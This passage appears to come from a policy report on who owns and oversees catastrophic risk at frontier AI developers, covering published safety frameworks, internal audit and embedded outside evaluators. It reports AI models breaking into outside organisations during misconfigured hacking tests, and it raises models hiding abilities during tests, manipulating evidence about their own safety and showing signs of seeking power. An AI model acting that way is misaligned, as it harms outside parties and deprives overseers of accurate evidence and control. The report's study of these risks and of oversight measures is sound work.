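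This partly supports Karnofsky's view, because Anthropic paused without a rule requiring it. But outsiders can learn little from a voluntary pause about what the company would do if a pause threatened its position. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the shares rose on the news and that the AI safety community had been increasingly critical of the company. Management could also end the pause when it liked, whereas lifting the old pledge required the safeguards to be ready or the board to change the policy.

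### Breaches during tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

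The Responsible Scaling Policy does not assign anyone ownership of the test environments. The officer approves "relevant" decisions about developing and deploying models, but these do not clearly include starting a hacking test or connecting one to the internet. The policy also focuses on catastrophic risks, and a break-in at three organisations falls well short of a catastrophe. As at OpenAI, a dangerous activity meant to make later releases safer fell outside the release procedure.

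The directors' right to information has the same gap. Anthropic must tell them promptly about a confirmed breach of the policy that creates a material safety risk. A test set up incorrectly may not breach the policy, however serious the result. Boeing's 24-hour rule suits such cases better because it depends on how serious an incident is, not on whether anyone has broken a policy.

Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, covers how it sandboxes models and monitors their behaviour during training and evaluations. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer must approve the report, which now includes test environments, and the board receives it.

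The same report describes a review before Anthropic starts using a model internally. A similar review before each risky test would be sensible, with a named person who must confirm that the model cannot reach real systems. An inspector can check for a misconfiguration without having to predict everything the model might do.

### When Claude does much of the building

Anthropic said in September that Claude, its family of models, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. This means that Claude can do most of a task from start to finish after a high-level instruction, under human supervision, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Mediafax's *Claude, asistentul AI creat de Anthropic, își va dezvolta următorul model*. About 90% of the work involves at least "collaboration", in which Claude does large amounts of work under close human guidance. In August, around 30,000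 agents were doing research and engineering. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings behind the 26% figure, so the ratings are not independent evidence.

A model cannot be a risk owner in any useful sense, because nobody can cut its bonus, dismiss it or question it in court. The owner must still be a person, most plausibly the executive who decides what the agents may work on and what they can access. But the argument for making builders own risks was partly that they know the system best, which is less true of someone who supervises thousands of agents than of someone who wrote the code.

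Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 30,000 agents finishes ten pieces of work a day and people can check 1% of the 300,000 results. If three results a day contain a serious hidden fault, people would check a faulty one about once every 33 days, and they might not recognise the fault. The owner could then truthfully report that staff had found almost nothing wrong.

Anthropic therefore has to use AI to check AI. It plans to log all critical development work and have models search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or other models. The August Risk Report includes Claude's review of the assessment of whether models like Claude might be dangerous. Such a review may catch mistakes that people missed, but it cannot count as assurance, because a flaw that affects the model's work might also affect its judgement of that work. The Responsible Scaling Policy recognises this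 problem and recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers should consider whether models have manipulated much of the evidence about their safety.

Someone must also decide when models have reached that point. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used for automated research, but admitted that the judgement was becoming more subjective than it would like. It revised the definition on 8 July. One test for the current threshold is whether AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic clarified that it would not count AI greatly speeding up research if other factors slowed it down and the overall pace stayed the same.

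Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect progress that keeps accelerating. The change still resembles the one at JPMorgan, where a new measure brought risk back under the limit, but Anthropic published and explained its change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had access to a private version of the report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Directors need this kind of second estimate, but METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered.

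Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. At the time, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was accusing the company of racing towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic has a commercial reason to pursue such AI. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

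The changes announced on 30 November include a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help with research on its successors. The wait gives people time to test the model before it influences the next one. For the wait to work as a check, someone outside the research teams would need the power to extend it if two weeks of testing have not shown whether the model is safe to use.

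## What twelve companies' published frameworks say about risk ownership

OpenAI and Anthropic have published who approves a release and which directors can question it, but most other developers have published much less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Most had no clearly defined risk owner, no executive whose job was to challenge a risk owner, and no board committee for AI risk.

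Twelve companies had published the frameworks they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver, and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42. Six others that made the same promise, including Mistral AI, had not published one.

### How the scoring worked

Stelling and her co-authors, who were all at SaferAI, turned the recommendations of Campos and colleagues into 65 weighted criteria. These cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% for partial coverage, 75% for substantial detail, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard.

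Vague promises lose points, so a company that says it "may" do something scores lower than one that says it "will". The scores are based on documents, which may not match practice. A company with careful managers can score badly because its framework is short, and a company can score well for strong promises that it ignores. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The method also cannot detect a process that works badly, such as an audit by people who know too little about AI.

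SaferAI was not a neutral judge either, because it had written the benchmark and helped G42 write the framework that came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them for favouritism.

Governance scores ranged from 7% at Cohere to 49% at Anthropic, with a median of 20%. A company that adopted the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would score 75%, which is 55 percentage points above the median. This was the largest such gap among the four areas. In risk analysis, which includes setting limits on acceptable risk, the gap was only 22 points because even the best provisions were weak.

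Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers may still have to invent good methods of risk analysis, whereas they can copy governance from banking, aviation and each other. This makes the low governance scores harder to excuse. But publishing a role is easier than giving someone the power to perform it. Some of the best provisions also come from companies that do not build the most capable models, and these companies may face less pressure to follow them.

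### Five roles, mostly missing

| Role | Highest score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly defined risk owners | Microsoft, 75% | Seven of the twelve at 10% or below |
| Risk committee of managers | G42, 90% | Median 0% |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Median 0% |
| Central team that coordinates all AI risk management | NVIDIA, 50% | Median 0% |
| Board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% each | Nine of the twelve at 10% or below |

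By contrast, ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their go/no-go rules. They were much better at describing when a model may go ahead than at saying who could object.

G42's committee of managers consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them builds models. The committee receives the results of tests for dangerous abilities at least every six months. Its members could question a research lead without worrying about the launch date, though they might need technical help to ask good questions.

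The scores for executive risk officers are less informative because they partly depend on whether someone holds the title. Anthropic received 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, although the role is ambiguous. Cohere received 25% because its chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist, whose job, by most definitions, is to build AI systems.

Naver's published framework gives its directors the most power. Its board, or the board's risk management committee, makes the final decision about a risky model, whereas OpenAI's directors can review and reverse a decision. Yet Naver scored only 10% for its system of reporting risk to senior managers and directors, so its board would be relying on whatever information managers chose to provide.

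### Why xAI's score for risk owners fell

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute had published governance ratings of five developers, using the same numbered criteria as the later study.

| Developer | Risk owners, July 2025 | Governance, July 2025 | Governance, later study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 48% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 38% | 35% |
| xAI | 75% | 23% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 16% | 12% |
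| Meta | 10% | 15% | 15% |

xAI was far ahead of the other four on risk owners. In the later study, its score on that criterion was 25%, with the comment that it had begun to think about ownership but gave few details.

The most likely reason is that xAI had rewritten its framework. As of July, it had published only a draft, dated February 2025. On 20 August it replaced the draft with its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). Stelling and colleagues found that the new text often used "may" where the draft had used "would", and that xAI had dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. They link these changes to lower scores for outside audit, escalation and information sharing, but do not specifically mention risk owners.

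In the next version, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published at the end of December, xAI wrote that "we integrate the approach of designating risk owners", who are responsible for reducing the risks it has identified. The wording committed xAI to little, because a company could honestly write this without having decided who is responsible for the risk of cyberattacks and who is responsible for the risk of losing control of a model.

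Stricter marking may explain part of the fall. Between the two sets of ratings, Anthropic's score for risk owners rose from 25% to 50% and OpenAI's score for outside audit fell from 75% to 50%, although neither company had changed its framework. The markers' judgement alone can therefore move a score by 25 points, but xAI's score fell by 50.

Risk ownership also has little effect on the totals. In the July ratings, it was one of four equally weighted criteria for decision-making, and decision-making made up a quarter of the governance score, so risk ownership counted for one-sixteenth. A developer with no risk owners would lose about 6 points out of 100. If the later study kept those weights, xAI's fall of 50 points on this criterion lowered its governance score by only about 3 points.

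### Google DeepMind's unnamed decision-makers

In July 2025, Google DeepMind scored 90% for having a committee that advises managers on risk. Its framework at the time named three councils, including an AGI Safety Council. In September, version 3.0 replaced their names with "appropriate governance function", so Stelling and colleagues lowered the score. The councils may have carried on as before, but outsiders no longer knew who was responsible.

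Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, keeps the phrase "appropriate governance function". If a model might give serious help with cyberattacks, staff develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk. For a model that has reached the critical level, they also write a safety case. DeepMind can release the model to outsiders only after the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable.

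This gives the unnamed function a lot of discretion. When deciding, it can consider marginal risk, which here means whether another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. It can also let DeepMind skip the main assessment of dangerous abilities before a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. It must first decide that the release would be acceptable even if the model had reached a dangerous level. This resembles a waiver, and its safety depends on whether the people who grant it also have a launch date to meet.

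Version 3.1 added a governance section of one short paragraph. The paragraph says DeepMind has "clearly defined" responsibilities for assessing and reducing risk at all levels of the organisation, but does not specify them. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update overall but found this section thin and the framework still too dependent on internal judgement.

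Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, is more specific. It states that DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. It also describes an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence.

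DeepMind has a named forum for release decisions, though the report does not identify the forum's members. The council gives some of Alphabet's directors a regular reason to discuss severe risks with the people who know most about those risks. But the council only advises, and it focuses on the long term, so it may never consider a particular release. Directors who have helped managers write a recommendation may also find it harder to challenge those managers later. Google can change either body without revising its safety framework.

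### Microsoft's executive officers

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is the most explicit of the four policies about who makes the final decision. It requires staff to rate each model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical, and to add safeguards until any high or critical rating falls to medium or low. If Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough, it must pause development and deployment.

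The documents then go to the "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, with a recommendation. The recommendation must include an argument that the safeguards are sufficient and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers decide whether to approve deployment. They must also check that staff made a good-faith attempt to find out everything the model can do.

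These officers run the governance programme, so they may be more independent than a research head who approves their own model. If they have no responsibility for revenue or launch dates, they come close to being a technical authority. But the framework does not identify them or describe their other duties, and it lets them delegate the decision without specifying to whom, so the delegate could be a senior risk specialist or a manager on the product team.

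Microsoft's 75% score for risk owners looks generous because the criterion requires a clearly defined owner for every important risk, while the company's framework gives a group of executives authority over whole models. One of them might be personally accountable for cyber risk, but readers can't tell from the framework.

Microsoft's February 2026 update added two risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but the company is still working out how to test for them and how much risk to accept. Whoever owns these risks therefore has no published limit to keep them under. The framework also refers to independent internal audit and "board oversight" but doesn't name a board committee.

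### Meta and xAI change their frameworks

Meta's older framework scored 75% for its go/no-go rules and mentioned a leadership team, but it included little about named risk owners. Its test for stopping development was also hard to meet because a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that made an attack easier might not meet that test if attackers already had another way to carry it out.

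On 8 April 2026, Meta replaced its earlier framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the new version as significantly updated and more rigorous. Meta says it followed the framework when it tested its Muse Spark model before deployment. Better tests would give a risk owner better information, but they do not establish who the owner is or who can overrule the owner.

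The natural candidate to own Meta's severe risks is Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, who leads its push to build more capable models. If he does own them, he has the same conflict of interest as the invented company's chief scientific officer. Weiss (2026) reported on 9 July, in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, that Meta claimed version 1.1 surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The update came three months after Meta presented the first version's safety report, so a board committee that met quarterly might have had only one meeting in between.

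xAI's latest version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June. The sentence about risk owners has moved from the section on governance to the one on reporting incidents. The owners must still reduce risks in advance, but the company does not name them or assign them particular risks. The new governance section mentions internal structures and legal and compliance reviews, with no executive, committee or board.

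The June version is stronger in some ways. It follows the European code more closely and requires a full risk assessment at least once a year. xAI also commits to proceeding with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, although the framework does not specify who decides.

But xAI removed its numerical limits. Under the December version, it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The MASK limit was lenient, but a director could check whether a model met it. The June version refers only to "risk tiers" and acceptable levels. It also omits an earlier promise that employees could anonymously report departures from the framework without retaliation.

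xAI, Google and Microsoft have signed the European code and should give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks, so European officials may know more than the public about risk ownership at these companies. Meta has not signed, so the Office would have to ask it for this information separately.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the newest set of ratings, moved Meta from sixth place to fourth and xAI from fourth to seventh, with a failing grade. Anthropic again had the best overall grade, partly because of its governance. The index covers many aspects of safety, so Meta's rise does not show that it has clearer risk owners than before.

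The table summarises the published arrangements. Meta's entries describe the framework it replaced in April 2026.

| Company | Who owns a severe risk | Who decides on release | What reaches the parent company's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No named person | DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Advice on long-term risks from a council that includes Alphabet directors |
| Microsoft | Executive officers as a group, or their delegates | The same officers or delegates | General board oversight; no named committee |
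| Meta (earlier framework) | Not clearly defined | A leadership team | No risk committee in the framework |
| xAI | Risk owners, not named | Not specified | Not specified |

### A laboratory inside a larger company

Microsoft and Amazon had long-established audit and compliance departments, but both scored lower on governance than Anthropic and OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that large companies had not described their existing practices in their AI frameworks. This seems plausible, because a young company has to create its structure and can write it down as it goes, while a large one can refer to "broader corporate governance procedures". Such a reference earns few points and outsiders learn little from it, even if the procedures work well.

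A large parent company also has advantages. It already has internal auditors, and because it has income from other products, its survival need not depend on the next model. It can afford to delay a release when a start-up might need the revenue to pay its staff.

The disadvantage is that a severe risk can look small to a parent company's board. California's SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in property damage. For an independent laboratory with annual revenue of $10 billion, that loss is 10% of revenue, which any board would notice. For a parent company with revenue of $400 billion, it is 0.25%. If the parent asks its businesses to report only risks above 1% of group revenue, or $4 billion, its directors may never hear of a $1 billion risk. A threshold based on harm to outsiders, such as the number of people who could die, would not rise with the company's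 size.

Size also makes the legal duty of oversight harder to enforce. Blue Bell made ice cream, so food safety was clearly a central risk for its directors to oversee. Alphabet's directors are responsible for search, advertising, cloud computing and self-driving cars as well as AI models. A shareholder would probably find it harder to show that they had ignored the most important risk, especially if the board had a reasonable system for overseeing risks in general.

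It can also be unclear whether the laboratory or the rest of the group owns a risk. At Google, DeepMind's forum reviews a new model, while separate forums review the products that use it. Suppose DeepMind approves a model for answering questions, and a product team later lets it control a web browser in which users are logged in to their bank. DeepMind's reviewers may not have considered browser use, and the product's reviewers may assume that DeepMind has already dealt with the model's hacking skills. Somebody has to own the risk of the combination, but neither a research head nor a product head has authority over both the model and the product.

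Microsoft has a similar boundary with other developers. When it fine-tunes another company's model, its framework requires the first round of tests for dangerous abilities if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning that uses less may fall only under Microsoft's general AI rules, even though a small amount of training can sometimes weaken a model's safeguards. Microsoft would control the version that customers use, although the original developer would know the model better.

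xAI's position became more complicated in February 2026, when SpaceX acquired it, according to a copy of xAI's news page on Longterm Wiki. The framework that xAI published four months later does not mention SpaceX's directors. They can presumably replace xAI's managers, so they have the power to stop a release, but nothing in the framework requires anyone to tell them about one.

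## Internal auditors and outside evaluators

Directors and the public cannot be sure that a company follows its safety framework if they hear only from the managers who own the risks. The main proposal is to have people who do not answer to those managers check compliance, whether they are internal auditors or outsiders with access to the company's confidential records.

### What internal auditors could tell the board

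In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) explains that the chief risk officer tells directors how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells them how much to trust that report. In the invented company with the hacking model, the chief risk officer might report a residual risk of 0.8% a year, and the head of internal audit might warn that the tests behind this figure were too weak.

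Internal auditors report to the board because directors depend on executives for information, and executives have some reason to present it favourably. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. An auditor whose career depended on the chief executive would have a similar reason to present information favourably.

AI labs have usually lacked internal auditors. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 makes it more likely to have them, since listed companies normally do. But internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, so they might spend most of their time on the company's accounts.

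Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's own tests may mislead it, and suggests what an auditor could do about each.

| Why a test result may mislead | What an internal auditor could do |
|---|---|
| Nobody tested for a particular ability | Examine how the company chooses its tests, and ask what other developers test for |
| The model behaves differently in the real world | Try to predict later results from early ones, to learn how well the tests generalise |
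| The people who built the model also tested it, and played down a worrying result | Sit in on discussions of the results and challenge biased readings |
| The model hid its abilities during the test | With enough technical skill, test how readily the model deceives |

Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own rules about pausing. A pause is extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors who attend meetings, interview staff and read documents might discover that a team had completed the required steps without properly assessing the safeguards.

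Internal auditors could also receive warnings from employees, though this is a less common role for them. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who threatens to fire the engineer for saying so. The auditors could take the concern to the directors without spreading dangerous technical details outside the company.

One of the three limits Schuett concedes is that internal audit takes up researchers' time and can delay decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay may also benefit the developer, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is only moderately reassuring, because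 investors were reacting to an embarrassing product, not to harm to outsiders.

Senior managers can also capture the auditors informally, as JPMorgan's traders did with their risk officers. The benefits also depend on the auditors' ability. Few people know both AI and auditing, so Schuett suggests developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. Neither group would have an established method to follow, and any method might soon be out of date.

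### What to audit, how often, and with what access

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, take up the practical questions that Schuett left open. They divide the possible subjects of an audit into three levels:

- Models: whether tests find dangerous abilities, and whether filters block harmful answers. This is the most direct check, but it needs scarce specialists, and its results date quickly as people find new ways around the filters.
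- Systems: whether access controls, monitoring, incident response and protection of the weights work in practice. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the necessary skills.
- Governance: whether the right people made a decision with the right information. These audits are the cheapest and their findings last longest, but they can miss what happens on the ground.

Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, shows why auditing governance alone is not enough. It had risk registers and written incident procedures, but in 2017 hackers exploited known weaknesses in its software that it had not fixed. The escapes from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were also largely failures of systems. Auditors who looked only at models and release decisions would probably have missed the danger.

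A company can employ its own auditors, outsource the whole function, or combine the two. Internal auditors can see secret material without taking it off the premises, and they learn how teams really work. Outsiders look more independent and may bring skills the company lacks. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in specialists when needed. The arrangement can change as a company grows. Monzo, a British online bank, moved from a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

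Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year. This is slow for AI, where major models appear roughly every 110 days. If a safeguard stops working at a random time between yearly audits, it stays broken for six months on average before an auditor looks, long enough for one or two major releases. But more frequent audits take safety staff away from their work. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest yearly audits for subjects that change slowly, such as governance, extra audits after serious incidents, and automated checks of some systems. They also describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks. Even these would have been too slow in July 2026, when OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations two days after taking a compromised service offline.

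An audit's value depends largely on what the auditors are allowed to see. They can learn what a company intends to do from its policies and minutes. They can judge whether a safeguard is well designed from written procedures, but to find out whether it works they need interviews, incident records and often technical logs. Some of this material would help a thief or a hacker, so Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms with no outside network connection, time limits, and recording of everything the auditors do. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked under similar limits when it read the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models.

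If a company still refuses access, the auditors should state that they can give only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion than the usual "reasonable assurance". Directors need to notice the difference, because a report that identifies no problems may mean only that the auditors saw very little.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the invented company's framework bars anyone outside the test team from using the hacking model until staff have tested the filter that blocks criminal requests. The company releases the model on 20 March, and the chief scientific officer tells the board that everyone followed the rule. The head of internal audit proposes an audit to check this, and the board approves it as part of the yearly plan. In Gomez and colleagues' sample plan, an audit of such a filter takes 100 days of work.

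The auditors collect evidence of several kinds, most of which Gomez and colleagues recommend.

| Evidence | What the auditors want to know |
|---|---|
| The safety framework | Which safeguards the model needed, and who could use it before they were ready |
| Minutes of the release meeting | Whether anyone objected, and what happened next |
| Full test reports on the filter | When the tests ended, and whether testers tried as hard as real attackers would |
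| Digital fingerprints of the tested and released models | Whether the two versions are identical |
| Access logs | Who used the model, and from what date |
| Interviews with testers and engineers | Whether the written record matches what people did |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code.

The tests ended on 14 March, six days before the release, but according to the access logs, 300 employees in sales and engineering had been using the model since 3 March. The fingerprints of the tested and released versions also differ. Engineers retrained the model on 17 March to make it faster, and nobody tested the filter on the new version.

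The company had therefore not held the model back, and the version it released was not the one it had tested. This could happen without anyone lying, because the chief scientific officer thought the rule applied only to customers and the engineers thought their update was too small to matter. Auditors with access only to the minutes and test reports would have found nothing wrong.

An untested version is now in public use, so the head of internal audit calls the chair of the board's audit committee the same day. The directors can order the company to test that version at once or withdraw it. In California, knowing of a probable breach of SB 53 would give them another reason to act.

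The written report rates the problem as high risk, explains its possible effects and recommends that the release software reject any version whose fingerprint does not match an approved test report. The chief scientific officer may correct factual mistakes in the draft but cannot change the rating. He accepts the recommendation, and the head of engineering becomes responsible for carrying it out by 30 June. The report then goes directly to the committee, which discusses it with the head of internal audit with no executives present.

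In July the auditors test the repair themselves. They try to release a harmless model with the wrong fingerprint and check whether the software blocks it, then read the access logs for the next real launch. If the repair has not been made, the committee can ask the chief scientific officer to explain why, and reduce his bonus if the explanation is poor.

An audit completed after a model's release can make the next release safer, but it comes too late for the one already out. Internal auditors normally have no power to block a release, and companies should be cautious about giving it to them because they would then be auditing their own decisions. A company that wants someone to check model fingerprints before each launch therefore also needs a technical authority.

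### Auditors from outside

Even a very good internal audit does little for the public, who may never see the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that internal audit alone is too close to the company to provide credible assurance. It calls for independent organisations to examine confidential records, verify developers' safety and security claims, and compare developers' practices with outside standards. Some of the paper's many authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which would gain from more demand for such work but are also among the organisations with the most experience of it.

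Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They place METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR based that review mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions, without directly inspecting the underlying sensitive evidence. At the second level, auditors would see more and rely less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading developers move to this level soon.

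At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, for instance by accounting for its use of computing power to check that it had not trained a powerful model in secret. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, so a developer determined to hide something from outside auditors could probably do so. Outside audits today can still catch honest mistakes, and perhaps careless ones.

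Brundage and colleagues also want an auditor's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. In the worked example, an outside certificate for the version tested on 14 March would have expired when the model was retrained three days later.

The paper's warning about who chooses the auditor is harder to act on. A contract can forbid the developer from tying payment to the result, but an auditor who hopes for another contract or continued access still has a reason to be lenient. The paper cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. It calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that avoid this dependence. The problem will grow as laws such as Illinois's SB 315 increase demand for audits.

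Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence if that client provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm that worked only for frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would need at least seven clients under the 15% limit and ten under the 10% limit. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it. The firm could take other work, or regulators could set a higher limit, as Brundage and colleagues reluctantly consider.

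### The evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators have access similar to an employee's, so they can follow a model through training and talk to the people making decisions about it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access under its scheme for independent evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

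METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR may publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed. These terms are better than outsiders had reason to expect, since Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets.

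Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. A middle tier will allow evaluators to see more and publish without approval. An evaluator's tier affects how much readers can rely on its report, because a favourable review is weaker evidence if the company had to approve its publication.

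The consulting company Accenture will also evaluate Anthropic's models, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also says that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

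OpenAI's progress is less clear. In October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, described OpenAI's scheme only as a promise.

According to the same report, Anthropic compared its scheme to the practice of placing permanent inspectors in large banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank inspector works for a regulator with legal powers and the bank cannot choose someone else, while Anthropic selected METR and agreed the terms with it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks have whole teams of inspectors and decades of established procedure.

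A small calculation supports his concern. Suppose a developer makes 40 decisions in three months about who may use a new model, and skips a required test in four of them. Evaluators who examined ten random decisions would miss all four failures about 30% of the time, and those who examined 20 would miss them about 5% of the time. METR can do better than random selection if employees tell it where to look, though they can point only to problems they have noticed. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to the team as they would to colleagues.

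In its November review, METR questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below the early warning threshold for automated research, which is some evidence that it will criticise the company hosting it. A serious objection just before an important launch will be a harder test. METR cannot stop the launch, so its influence will depend on how quickly it can publish and whether Anthropic's directors listen.

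### Experts with a stake in the result

The people best able to judge a frontier model often work for a developer, used to work for one, or own shares in one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate AI risks. Participants thought that useful estimates need people who understand both AI development and a field such as cyberattacks, and that very few people do, a shortage that also affects audits.

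An auditor who owns shares in the developer she audits has a conflict of interest. Suppose she holds $2 million in shares, and a critical report would delay a launch and lower the share price by 5%. Publishing the report would cost her $100,000. If she discloses the holding, readers can treat her conclusions more cautiously, but she would still lose the money by publishing.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them, because excluding every shareholder might leave too few qualified people. This is a sensible compromise, but it works only if the lead auditor understands the subject well enough to question the specialists. Otherwise the lead will merely sign off on important judgements made by shareholders on the team. Former employees of private companies also find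 it hard to sell their shares quickly, though Anthropic's listing should help its own former staff once any restrictions on selling have ended.

Another remedy is a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. It gives former colleagues time to become less close and makes it harder for a developer to reward a friendly auditor with a job. The drawback is unusually serious in AI, where a year away from the newest models can make an expert much less useful. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees answer narrow technical questions for an audit that someone else leads. Gomez and colleagues raise a similar concern about moves within a company, since someone who goes from a safety team to internal audit may end up checking safeguards she helped design.

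Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also opposed letting one organisation provide services to a developer and later audit it. Accenture's staff are to test the safeguards on Anthropic's models, so they should not help design those safeguards. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, and a frightening report about a leading model could hurt that business.

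The most promising idea is to assign evaluators at random instead of letting developers choose them, which Jackson and colleagues list as a subject for research. Suppose one of five qualified organisations is known to be lenient. A developer that can choose its evaluator can hire the lenient one every time, and the other four will notice that they are losing work because they are stricter. Under random assignment, the lenient organisation gets about a fifth of the audits, and the others gain nothing by copying it. Each assignment could last several years so that evaluators have time to learn how the company works.

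Random assignment needs an independent body to run it and more qualified evaluators than now exist. Until both exist, board directors who do not work for the company could select the evaluators, agree their access and decide whether to renew their contracts. The evaluators would still depend on the company, but the research head would have less power over the people checking the risks of that research.
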